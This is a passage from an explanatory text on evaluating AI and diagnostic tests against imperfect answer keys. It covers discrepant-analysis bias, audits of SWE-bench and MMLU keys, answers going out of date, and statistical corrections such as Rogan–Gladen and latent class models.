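Laboratories kept using the method after Hadgu's criticism and the FDA's 2007 advice against it. *Development and Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Test in a Low-Resource Setting*, a study of a chlamydia test in Fiji, used a third test only where the new test and the reference disagreed. The reference answer was then whichever result two of the three tests gave, so the new test's own result helped determine the answer it was scored against. In *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test for Detection of Chlamydia trachomatis*, the sensitivity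 for urine samples was 100.0% after DNA sequencing settled the disputed results, but infections that both tests missed could not have lowered that figure.

The effect on published results can be large. In *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department*, discrepant analysis raised the share of positive results counted as correct from 71.0% to 84.3%. Some of that rise may be genuine correction, but the study's design can't separate it from the bias. A systematic review, *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs)*, warns that recent studies of vaginal swabs may have overestimated accuracy because of this bias.

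### Checking some of the agreements

An evaluator can remove the bias by also checking a random sample of the agreements. In the example with 1,000 items, the expert checks 180 of the 900 agreements and finds that about 10 are wrong. Scaled up to all 900, this gives

10 × 900 / 180 = 50 shared errors

Subtracting these from the 950 items that count as correct after the re-check leaves 900, or 90%, the true accuracy.

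The estimate depends on which agreements are sampled. Its standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so it would usually fall between 87% and 93%. The expert has now checked 280 items. If these had been drawn at random from the whole test, the standard error would have been about 1.5 points, only slightly higher. Re-checking every disagreement is therefore mainly useful for repairing the key, and an evaluator who only wants to know the model's accuracy can use a random sample of all items.

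For *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) used a language model to audit the answer keys of four medical benchmarks, and they included some undisputed answers. Every question the model flagged received a second review.

| Questions | Number checked | Faults after second review |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve models missed | 107 | 65 |
| Leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 |
| All twelve models solved (random sample) | 60 | 0 |

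The last row is reassuring, but finding no faults in a sample of 60 questions is still compatible with a fault rate of up to about 5%. The auditor may also have made the same mistakes as the other models. Having a doctor check the same 60 questions would have provided much better evidence for little extra work.

If nobody can check the answers on which the model and the key agree, the FDA recommends reporting the original comparison and listing the verdicts on the disagreements separately, without combining them into a revised score. Readers can then see that the key contains errors and how often the model was right when the two disagreed.

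### An AI that looks for clots in the lungs

*Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* (Langius-Wiffen, de Jong and colleagues, 2023) used discrepant analysis to test an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The AI and the hospital's original radiology reports agreed on 3,221 of 3,316 CT scans, and the researchers treated those answers as correct. Two readers reviewed the other 95 scans, and a third settled any disagreements. Against the resulting reference answers, the AI had a sensitivity of 96.8% and the original reports 91.6%.

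The researchers acknowledge that they did not re-check the cases where the AI and the radiologists' reports agreed, but argue that shared errors would not have affected the comparison. They are right about which of the two is more sensitive, because a clot that both missed lowers both sensitivities. However, any such clots would mean that the reported sensitivities are too high. The AI and the reports agreed that 2,588 patients had no clot. If 1% of those patients did have one, the sensitivities would be about 93.4% for the AI and 88.4% for the reports. Such misses are plausible, since 46 of the 60 clots that only the radiologists missed were in small, subsegmental branches of the arteries.

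The comparison may also favor the AI because the readers who settled the 95 disputes could see both its output and the original report. If they tended to trust the AI when they were unsure, part of its lead comes from that trust. A reader who saw neither could have reviewed the 95 scans again, along with 300 chosen at random from those that the AI and the original report had both called negative. Finding no clots in those 300 would have been good evidence that fewer than 1% of the scans both called negative contained a missed clot.

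### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because the model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team verified any fault they reported. The auditors found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, the tests for one task import a function called "get_annotation", a name that the task description never mentions, so a working repair that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

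If the engineers were right, at least 82 tasks are faulty, or 16% of the benchmark. The 59.4% fault rate cannot be applied to the other 362 tasks, because the auditors chose the 138 for being suspicious. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) shows how much this kind of selection can matter on VQA v2, a benchmark of questions about images. At most three of ten annotators had given the official answer on 53% of the questions that all models failed, compared with 13% of all questions.

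A list of failures also leaves out tasks that a model passes when it shouldn't. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Auditors who started from GPT-5.2's failures would have missed these tasks, as well as tests too weak to catch a bad fix. METR's review by project maintainers suggests that such weak tests are common.

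OpenAI's July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement, looked for weak tests as well. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter examined the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests for all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286. Two separate reviews then covered those 286:

| | Tasks judged broken | Share of all 731 | Share with weak tests as the main fault |
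|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement | 200 | 27.4% | 4.1% |
| Five software engineers per task | 249 | 34.1% | 9.4% |

OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken lies between the two counts. Neither review covered the 445 unflagged tasks, so each count is a lower bound if its reviewers judged correctly. If one in ten of the unflagged tasks were also broken, that would add about six percentage points. The filter is probably worse at catching weak tests than strict ones, because a bad repair that passes leaves no error message to investigate.

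The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, but only 72.6% are sound if the agents' count is right, and 65.9% if the engineers' count is right. At least 7.7 points of the model's score must therefore come from broken tasks by the agents' count, or 14.4 points by the engineers' count. Tasks whose main fault was a weak test are too few to account for either figure. Either the model guessed or remembered requirements that the instructions left out, or the reviewers were too quick to call some tasks broken. The engineers could have reviewed some unflagged tasks in the same batch, without knowing which they were, to show how often they object to a sound one.

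Both audits are strong evidence that the benchmarks have many faults, and they justify OpenAI's decision to stop recommending them. But neither can produce a corrected score for any model, because removing the broken tasks that the auditors found would leave an unknown number of others. Tasks that gave models undeserved passes are probably overrepresented among those that remain.

### Unanimous objections to MMLU

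Researchers can select disputes more strictly by re-checking only questions where many models agree on an answer that differs from the key. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports a December 2026 study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, who ran 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 questions from MMLU. On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, and it differed from the key. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the researchers could not settle the other six. The models' shared answer was right on 61 of the 63.

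One question asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when an American buys an entertainment system made in China. According to the answer key, both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is the standard textbook answer.

Yue and Vance could also measure how much their method misses, because the MMLU-Redux audit by Gema and colleagues had already corrected 85 keys in the same set. The models objected unanimously to only 34 of those keys, so the method missed 51, or 60%. If it misses the same proportion of all wrong keys, the 63 it found would be part of a total of about 158, or 2.9% of the questions. This estimate is rough because the errors that Gema and colleagues found may have been unusually easy or hard for models to notice. At least 114 keys are wrong, counting the 85 known errors and 29 new ones.

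Correcting the 61 keys where the models were right would raise every model's score by 1.1 percentage points. The ranking of the 12 models would not change, because a question entered the list only if all of them gave the same answer. Corrections based on the models' unanimous answers therefore can't help anyone decide which of those models is best.

Unanimity is also much weaker evidence on questions that are too hard for the models. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), eight AI answers agreed on 29% of the questions in MedXpertQA, a difficult medical benchmark, and 79.0% of those unanimous answers were wrong according to the key. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) therefore calls conflicts between the models' shared answer and the key only candidates for correction. When two models in that study were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared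 with 26–27% when the researchers shuffled the answers between questions.

Finding no errors among the disputed answers does not show that the answer key is correct. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, checked the keys of multiple-choice exam questions that at most one model had answered correctly. It corrected two answers in one exam and found no errors in two others, but this check would have missed any wrong answer in the key that two or more models also gave.

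### Choosing which models to re-check

An auditor who re-checks only one model's failures can also give that model an unfair lead. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 40 items in a test of 1,000 yes-or-no items. Model A is right on 20 of those items and shares the key's error on the other 20, while Model B does the reverse. The two models are equally accurate and have the same score. The auditor re-checks the items that Model A failed and corrects the key on the 20 where it was right. Model A gains 20 marks. Model B loses 20 because it had matched the old answers, and it still gets no credit for the 20 items where it was right and the key was wrong. Model A now leads by four percentage points, although the two models are equally accurate.

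Epoch AI avoided most of this bias in January 2026, when it re-ran the misworded FrontierMath problem on every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. It chose models by their Tier 4 score rather than by their earlier answers to that problem, so a model could lose the point as well as gain it. The models it left out could have gained at most one point from a re-run.

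## Keeping the answers up to date

Some answers that pass an audit will later go out of date, so an evaluator also needs to know roughly how fast this happens.

### How correct answers become wrong

Reference answers can become wrong when facts change. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the world's most populous country in SelfAware, a benchmark from 2023. The reference answer is China, so a model that correctly answers India is marked wrong.

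Medical societies also revise their guidelines as new drugs arrive. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of South Korea's obesity guidelines, where a treatment that fit the 2018 version may no longer be recommended in the 2024 version.

A reference answer can become outdated when only the evidence changes. In 2011, reviewers for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical research, concluded that better studies were needed to tell whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019, they had concluded that the drugs may help a little. The 2011 answer was a fair summary of the evidence at the time, so no audit that year could have found it wrong. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) collects hundreds of such reversals.

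If a program does the grading, a change to a website or software can have the same effect. One task in OSWorld, a benchmark in which AI agents operate a virtual computer, relied on a download option that speedtest.net later removed, according to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025).

### The arithmetic of ageing

If 4% of the current answers in a key become outdated each year, about 11.5% of the key will be outdated after three years (1 − 0.96³) and about 33.5% after ten.

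This treats every answer as equally likely to change, but the date of a battle will stay the same while the name of a prime minister won't. If a share t of the items can change at all, and a share h of those change each year, then after n years

outdated share = t × (1 − (1 − h)ⁿ)

Suppose the answers to a fifth of the items can change, and each year a fifth of those that are still correct become outdated. The outdated share of all items is again 4% after one year, but it is 9.8% after three years and 17.9% after ten, and it can never pass 20%. An evaluator who assumes that another 4% become outdated every year will therefore overestimate the later share.

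### How much of a key is outdated

Jiang and colleagues measured how outdated five benchmarks of factual knowledge had become. They used a language model to pick out the time-sensitive questions and an automated search to look up the answers as of July 2025. The last column below is the product of the other two.

| Benchmark | Time-sensitive questions | Share of those outdated | Share of whole benchmark outdated |
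|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (2017) | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ (2019) | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions (2019) | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA (2022) | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware (2023) | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

The BoolQ figure looks like a mistake. In the study's results, GPT-4o-mini gave the up-to-date answer to 77.8% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, and 17.1% of the questions had that answer marked wrong. If both figures come from the same runs, the up-to-date answer was marked right on 60.7% of the questions, so at most 39.3% of the reference answers can be outdated. The study also reports 63.78% and 24.19% as the accuracy of another model, Qwen2.5-14B, on BoolQ and Natural Questions, so a copying error may have affected both rows.

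The figures in the other rows are probably somewhat too high. People checked 105 of the retrieved answers and found 89.5% accurate, and a wrong retrieved answer can make a correct reference answer look outdated. The figures also include reference answers that were wrong from the start rather than outdated.

Outdated answers therefore seem to be a modest problem for general benchmarks, compared with the other faults auditors find. The same is true of medical exam questions. Of the 125 faults Nananukul and Kejriwal reported in their audit of medical answer keys, only three were outdated answers, while 63 were ambiguous questions. The auditing model may have missed some recent changes in medical practice, but exams mostly test settled knowledge.

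An answer key based on current research goes out of date faster. Vladika and colleagues found 1,535 questions on which Cochrane had published more than one review, and the conclusion had changed on 512 of them, a third. Reviewers often update a review because new evidence has appeared, so this rate is likely to be higher than for medical questions in general. But another 12,122 reviews had never been updated, and some of their conclusions may also be out of date.

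### Who gains from an old key

When a reference answer is outdated, a model that knows the current answer loses a point, and a model that has learned only the old one gains a point. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4o-mini lost points for up-to-date answers on 23.1% of the time-sensitive questions, and Llama 3 8B, an older and smaller model, lost them on 8.1%. Over the whole benchmark, these losses come to 4.5 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 1.6 for Llama. Both models will have regained some points by repeating outdated answers. Across all the models and benchmarks that Jiang and colleagues tested, scoring against current answers would have given a higher score than scoring against the benchmark's own answers in 70% of cases.

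Guan and colleagues used language models to compare successive versions of medical guidelines and to write 721 multiple-choice questions on which the versions disagree. Each question has one option from the newer guideline, one from the older, two that fit neither, and "I don't know".

| | Chose the current answer | Chose the outdated answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9% | 25.3% |

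GPT-5 leads Llama by nearly 16 points when graded against the current answers, but Llama would lead by 10 if an evaluator had kept the old ones. The questions named the year of the newer guideline, so the figures may differ for undated questions. In a benchmark where 5% of the items were of this kind, using the old answers would lower GPT-5's score by 2.8 points and Llama's by 1.5, which could reverse their ranking only if their scores were close.

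Vladika and colleagues scored eight models on the 512 questions whose verdicts had changed, first against the previous verdicts and then against the latest. They used F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds, averaged over the three possible verdicts (supported, refuted and not enough information). Under the latest verdicts, Llama 3.3 rose from 26.7 to 34.1, moving from last place to second, and GPT-4o fell from 34.1 to 31.1, moving from third to seventh.

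The experiment is good evidence that updating a key can reorder models, but weak evidence about which of them is up to date. The researchers suggest that Llama 3.3's training may have given more weight to recent text. But random guessing would score about 33 on this test, so most of the models did little better than chance. Also, "Not enough information" was the right answer to 237 questions under the old key and 160 under the new one, so a model that tends to give definite answers could have improved its score without any knowledge of the new research.

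### The broken browser tasks in OSWorld

OSWorld's graders are programs that check the state of the virtual computer after the agent has finished. For tasks in the Chrome browser, many check for particular elements in a web page's code. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks had broken because websites had changed their layout, addresses or functions. An agent could do what the user asked and still fail because the grader checked for an element that no longer existed.

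Zhu and colleagues report that this understated the performance of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on OSWorld, by 28 percentage points. That figure covers only the 46 Chrome tasks, and the 13 broken tasks are 28% of those. The agent's score could therefore be 28 points too low only if it should have passed all 13. This seems unlikely for an agent that scored 40% on the whole benchmark after repairs, so 28 points is better read as an upper limit. The effect on the overall score was much smaller, because the broken tasks are only 3.5% of the full benchmark of 369.

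XLANG Lab, which built OSWorld, released a repaired version in July 2025. About ten people had spent two months working on some 300 reported problems, including bookings for dates that had passed and websites that had started to block automated visitors. The team had already spent more than 400 hours checking the benchmark before its first release.

The repairs made it harder to compare scores over time. XLANG Lab upgraded the benchmark in place and says that it mainly changed the graders, to keep scores continuous. Epoch AI found in a review that the update had affected most of the task instructions, and that the developers had since changed about another 10%. People still call all these versions OSWorld. If an agent scores higher than its predecessor, the agent may be better, or the developers may have repaired tasks that the predecessor had no chance of passing.

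### What each remedy costs

The easiest remedy is to put a date in the question. "Which country had the largest population in 2020?" will always have the same answer. But as time passes, the question increasingly tests knowledge of the past. When Guan and colleagues asked about the older guidelines by year, the models' accuracy was only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on the current ones, and search tools helped only a little. A doctor needs to know the older guidelines to interpret a patient's old records, but they aren't needed to answer a patient who asks about treatment today.

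Tying a question to a supplied text has a similar effect. BoolQ comes with a passage for each question. If the task is to report what the passage says, an old passage doesn't make the key wrong, but it makes the score a poor measure of current knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the up-to-date answers 2.7 points more often than with the key when it wasn't given the passages, and 12.2 points less often when it was.

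An evaluator can also give each changeable item an expiry date and stop counting it after that date until someone has checked it. This prevents most outdated answers from affecting the score, but the test shrinks and its content shifts. Suppose a model gets 80% of the stable items right and 60% of the changeable ones, which make up a fifth of the test. Its score rises from 76% to 80% after the changeable items expire, although the model is the same. To compare the new score with older results, the evaluator has to recalculate the older results using only the remaining items.

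Live retrieval looks up the answer at the time of the test. FreshQA uses web search to keep its answers current. *EverydayBench* (2026) has no stored answers for its 77 tasks on the live web. Instead, people set the criteria for success in advance, and the evaluators check an agent's claims against the pages it cites. Live retrieval suits tasks that require current information, but two runs a few months apart are different tests, and the retrieved answers can be wrong. If retrieval is right 89.5% of the time, as in the study by Jiang and colleagues, it improves on an originally correct key only once more than 10.5% of the changeable answers are outdated. If a fifth of those answers change each year, that takes about six months.

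Scheduled review keeps people in charge of the answers. With 4% of answers changing each year, an annual review keeps the outdated share below 4%, while a review every three years lets it reach 11.5%. Reviewers can save a lot of work by checking only the time-sensitive items, about 800 of the 7,830 in Natural Questions. For medical answer keys, it is better to review when a new guideline comes out than at fixed intervals. Some formats are also harder to update. *From Guidelines to Guarantees* (2025) notes that patient cases and graded conversations are expensive to write and can't be regenerated when a guideline changes.

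The last option is to remove whatever can change. Zhu and colleagues advise developers to freeze the test environment at release, and *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) uses 31 websites that the benchmark hosts itself. Scores then stay comparable for years, but the test is less realistic because an agent never encounters a redesigned page or a robot check. The drawback is more serious in medicine, where removing every question whose answer might change would remove the ones that test whether a model gives patients outdated advice.

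For most benchmarks, the best approach is probably to put a date in each question and regularly review the items whose answers can change. Live retrieval is worthwhile when the evaluator specifically wants to know whether a model is up to date.

### Versions and old scores

All the remedies will change the test at some point, except dating the questions from the start and freezing the test. These changes do much less damage to comparisons between scores if each version of the answer key is numbered, as FrontierMath's versions are, and every published score is reported with its version number.

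*ClinicalBench* (2026), a test of questions about hospital records, provides both its original and corrected answers, and states that all its reported scores use the corrected set. Its list of corrections has 53 changes, but the two sets differ on 54 items because someone made another change after writing the list. A program that compares the two sets will produce a more reliable list than people's notes.

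The subset of tasks matters as well as the version of the benchmark. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page lets evaluators leave out eight tasks that need a Google Drive account, so scores on 361 and 369 tasks are both valid. An agent that passes 250 of the 361 scores 69.3%, but its score on the full set could range from 67.8% to 69.9%. *RSIAgent* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by reporting that its results come from the August 8, 2026 release of OSWorld 2.0 and cover the offline subset, which has 82 of the 108 tasks. It also reports that one task failed to start and counts as zero.

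What to do with old results depends on the kind of change:

| Change | Treatment of old results |
|---|---|
| Correction to the keyed answer or the grader | Regrade the stored answers |
| New wording, options, tools or environment | Run the models again |
| Item removed | Recalculate the old scores without it |

*WorkBench Revisited* (2026), an update to a test of AI agents doing office work, has examples of the first two. An error in calculating a cut-off date changed the reference answers to a few email and calendar tasks. Evaluators can correct this by regrading if they saved what the agents did. Agents were also told to assign work to the person with the fewest or most tasks, which was impossible because the search tool returned at most five results. The developers raised the limit to 200, so evaluators need to run the agents again.

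Regrading is right when the reference answer was always wrong, but it can mislead when the world has changed. A model that named China as the most populous country in 2020 was correct. Regrading its stored answer against today's key would measure whether the answer is still true rather than how good the model was. The evaluator should keep the old score with the old version of the test. To compare that model with another one now, the evaluator should run both on the new version.

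New runs have problems too, because companies update the models they host without notice. Nananukul and Kejriwal therefore recorded the exact model identifier and the time of every request. A company may also have withdrawn the old model. If some models can still run, testing them on both the old and new versions of the test shows how much of a rise in scores comes from the new test. Evaluators should not choose models based on who would benefit from the correction. Epoch AI mostly avoided this bias when it re-ran a single FrontierMath problem.

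Corrections to a benchmark also have to reach other benchmarks that copied its questions. Land and Bikel traced errors in the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K into later benchmarks that had reused its questions, sometimes in many generated variants. Developers who borrow questions should record which version of the source benchmark they used, and check the source's list of changes before each new release of their own.

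## Estimating accuracy when the key is known to be imperfect

After auditing a random sample of a key, evaluators know roughly how many of its answers are wrong, but not which ones. They can still estimate a model's true accuracy from its score, and the precision of that estimate depends largely on what they assume about the errors.

### Bounds that need only the error rate

Suppose a model matches 86% of a key in which 10% of the answers are wrong. A score can differ from true accuracy by at most the key's error rate, so the model's true accuracy is between 76% and 96%. It is 76% if the model gave the keyed answer on every wrongly keyed item, and 96% if it answered all of those items correctly.

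A range of 20 points is occasionally narrow enough. If a task needs only 75% accuracy, this model qualifies.

The upper limit on true accuracy falls as a model's score rises above the score ceiling, 1 − e. A model that scores 95% against the same key, which is wrong on 10% of the items, differs from it on only 5%. The model must therefore share at least half of the key's errors, and its true accuracy can't exceed 95%. A model that scored 100% would share all of the errors, so its true accuracy would be exactly 90%.

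The error rate is usually an estimate too. If auditors found 10 wrong answers among 100 random items, the true rate could easily be from 4% to 16%. At 16%, the bounds for the first model widen to 70% and 98%. Medical researchers have a similar method for calculating upper and lower limits on a new test's sensitivity and specificity when the error rates of the reference are known. The systematic review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* attributes this method to Emerson and colleagues.

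### Correcting for independent errors

An evaluator who wants a single figure can rearrange the basic formula for measured accuracy to give true accuracy, a:

a = (A − er) / (1 − e − er)

As before, A is measured accuracy and r is the chance that a wrong answer to a wrongly keyed item matches the key. With A = 0.857, e = 0.10 and r = 1/3, the result is (0.857 − 0.033) / 0.867 = 0.95, the true accuracy in the example that introduced the formula.

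The correction assumes that the model is just as likely to be right on wrongly keyed items as on the others. Suppose a second model is right on 90% of the correctly keyed items but on only 40% of the wrongly keyed ones, where it gives the keyed answer half the time. Its score is 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 86%, and its true accuracy is 85%. The correction gives 95%, which is much less accurate than the uncorrected score. A better estimate of r would not help, because the result stays between 95% and 96% for every possible value of r.

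The two models have nearly the same score, although their true accuracies are ten points apart. The formula's output shows a problem only when a score is above the ceiling, because the corrected accuracy then exceeds 100%.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

This formula is a special case of one that epidemiologists have used for decades. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of how many have a disease. Their correction is

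prevalence = (share positive + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For a benchmark, "has the disease" corresponds to "answered correctly" and "tests positive" corresponds to "matches the key". Under the independence assumption, a correct answer matches the key with probability 1 − e and a wrong answer matches it with probability er. Substituting these probabilities gives the formula for a.

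In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues work through an example with HIV tests. Of 225 pregnant participants in an East African study, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. An earlier validation study had put the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%, so the corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, which was estimated from 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. If one more of them had tested positive, the estimated prevalence would have been below zero.

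*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the correction to benchmarks where a language model marks the answers. People mark a smaller calibration set, which the evaluator uses to estimate how often the judge passes right answers and fails wrong ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to GPT-5.4's judgments of whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. A calibration set of 164 pairs gave a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%, which the researchers used to correct the results for 65,704 pairs.

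A poor judge makes the correction unstable. If a judge passes 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, the correction's denominator is 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the share of answers it passes becomes an error of ten points in the estimate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with an AI agent that handles transactions, in which the judge reported no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23. The correction fails here because it can't turn a count of zero into a positive number, however well the evaluator knows the judge's error rates.

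The judge must also make errors at the same rates on the calibration set as on the answers being evaluated. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that evaluators who reuse one calibration set for several models assume this. Suppose a judge passes 95% of right answers from any model, but only 10% of the first model's wrong answers and 30% of the second's, because the second model's mistakes are more convincing. If the second model is right 70% of the time, the judge passes 75.5% of its answers. Correcting that figure with the judge's error rates on the first model gives 77%, which is further from the true 70% than the uncorrected figure.

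### Two tests, two populations and no gold standard

The Rogan–Gladen correction requires someone to check a few answers against a trusted standard, but latent class models don't. These models treat the correct answer as a hidden category and infer the accuracy of several fallible tests from how often the tests agree. The Dawid–Skene algorithm for combining experts' votes uses a latent class model.

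Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, worked out a solution for two tests. Everyone in a population takes both, and the results fall into four groups: both positive, only the first positive, only the second positive, and both negative. The four shares must add up to 100%, so only three can vary freely. But there are five unknowns, namely the sensitivity and specificity of each test and the prevalence of the disease. A second population with a different prevalence adds three more free shares and only one more unknown. That makes six observed frequencies for six unknowns, and the equations can be solved. The equation for people who test positive on both tests, for example, is

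share positive on both = π × Se₁ × Se₂ + (1 − π)(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)

where π is the prevalence, and Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity of each test. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the tests err independently once the patient's true condition is fixed. Using the same Se and Sp in both populations assumes that each test is equally accurate in both. There is always a mirror-image solution in which sick and healthy people swap places, so the researcher must also assume that the tests do better than chance.

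Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis:

| Result | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 14 | 887 |
| Only Mantoux test positive | 4 | 31 |
| Only Tine test positive | 9 | 37 |
| Both negative | 528 | 367 |

From these eight counts they estimated that 2.7% of the first population and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the Mantoux and Tine tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%. These rates are close to the estimates, but they came from the same study as the sanatorium data, and the comparison did not cover false alarms. Hui and Walter considered independence reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but it is less clearly reasonable for two skin tests.

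### How shared errors mislead the method

Because the six equations use up all six frequencies, no data remain to test the assumptions. Suppose a model and a key are each right on 90% of yes-or-no items and are wrong together on 5%, whichever answer is correct. The correct answer is "yes" for 20% of the items in one group and 60% in the other. If the evaluator treats the model and the key as two independent tests, the equations give a very different picture:

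| | Truth | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model | 90% | 94.7% |
| Accuracy of the key | 90% | 94.7% |
| Items on which both are wrong | 5% | 0.3% |
| "Yes" items in the first group | 20% | 23.2% |
| "Yes" items in the second group | 60% | 58.9% |

The estimates reproduce the observed frequencies exactly, so no test of fit could reject them. But the method counts most of the shared errors as correct answers, so it overstates the accuracy of both the model and the key.

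*When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) collects real cases in which latent class estimates could be compared with a gold standard. One comes from *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (Pepe and Janes, 2007), which used the results of three hearing tests on 666 people. By the gold standard, the tests wrongly flagged 36% to 54% of people with normal hearing, while the latent class estimates were 13% to 31%.

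In another case, researchers asked 954 University of Maryland graduates three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a failing or near-failing grade. According to the university's records, about a quarter of those who had received such a grade did not admit it on the first question. The latent class model estimated this share at 2.1%. Many graduates who forgot or hid a bad grade probably did so on all three questions, and the model treated their consistency as evidence that their answers were true.

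Spencer explains that, under widely applicable conditions, the model's hidden category is the one that makes the tests look most accurate, which may not be the true one. Even without this bias, the estimates can be too imprecise to be of much use. When other researchers applied Hui and Walter's method to 411 burglary and car theft cases in which both the judge and the jury reported a verdict, they estimated that judges would wrongly convict 0% of innocent defendants, with a standard error of 40 percentage points.

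### Replies to the criticism

Some defenders argue that the assumption of independent errors is often realistic and that researchers can check it if they have enough tests. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, a study of genetic testing, looked for correlated errors between laboratory methods and found no convincing evidence of them. But such checks can easily miss dependence large enough to matter. Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues (2016), in *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, ran simulations based on three real studies and found that tests of fit often failed to detect it at the sample sizes typical of diagnostic research.

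Researchers can also build the dependence into the model. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, found that choosing the wrong form of dependence biases the results, and that with few tests the data may not show which form is right. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* therefore recommends specifying the dependence beforehand, based on how the tests work.

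A third reply is that the alternatives are no better. *Bayesian latent class analysis produced diagnostic accuracy estimates that were more interpretable*, a study of tuberculosis outside the lungs, notes that comparing a test with an imperfect reference is also known to give wrong estimates. This is true, and treating a key as perfect is a stronger assumption than treating its errors as independent. But shared errors can make both methods overstate a model's accuracy, and the latent class estimate looks as if it has already been corrected for errors in the key.

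### Latent class models and language models

Evans (2022) says in *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data* that medical researchers have already solved the problem of measuring classifiers without correct labels. Their solution requires independent errors, but language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli found that nine models from seven families were worth about two independent votes. The errors of a model and a human key may be less alike, but models also learn people's misconceptions from the text they train on.

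The assumption of equal accuracy in both populations is no easier to meet. If an evaluator compares chest X-rays from a screening programme and an emergency department, disease will be much more common in the emergency group, but it will often also be more advanced and easier to see. Both the AI and the radiologists would then miss fewer cases in that group. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) instead forms the two groups from a model's scores. This is convenient, but people probably make more labelling mistakes on cases where the model's scores are uncertain.

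*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) tested Hui and Walter's method on two classifiers trained on the same breast cancer data, after using software to divide the cases into two groups. The method estimated the share of cancers at 82% in one group, where the true figure was 64%, and at 4% in the other, where it was 12%. Errors this large would also make an estimate of a model's accuracy unreliable.

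For language models, latent class estimates are therefore most useful as a range calculated under several assumptions about shared errors. A few trusted answers narrow that range. According to NIH's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, Albert and Dodd later found that checking even a small percentage of cases against a gold standard makes the estimates insensitive to those assumptions.

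### Correcting a cheap key with a small checked sample

If experts are going to check a random sample anyway, the evaluator doesn't need a model of how errors arise. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) illustrates the usual choice as one between 100 human labels, which are unbiased but imprecise, and 5,000 automatic labels, which are precise but may be biased. Prediction-powered inference combines them. In words, the formula in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) is

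estimate = λ × (average cheap score on the unchecked answers) + average of (expert score − λ × cheap score) on the checked answers

The cheap score is 1 if the cheap key or automated judge marks an answer correct and 0 if not, and the expert score works the same way. λ sets how much weight the cheap scores get. When λ is 0, the estimate uses only the expert scores.

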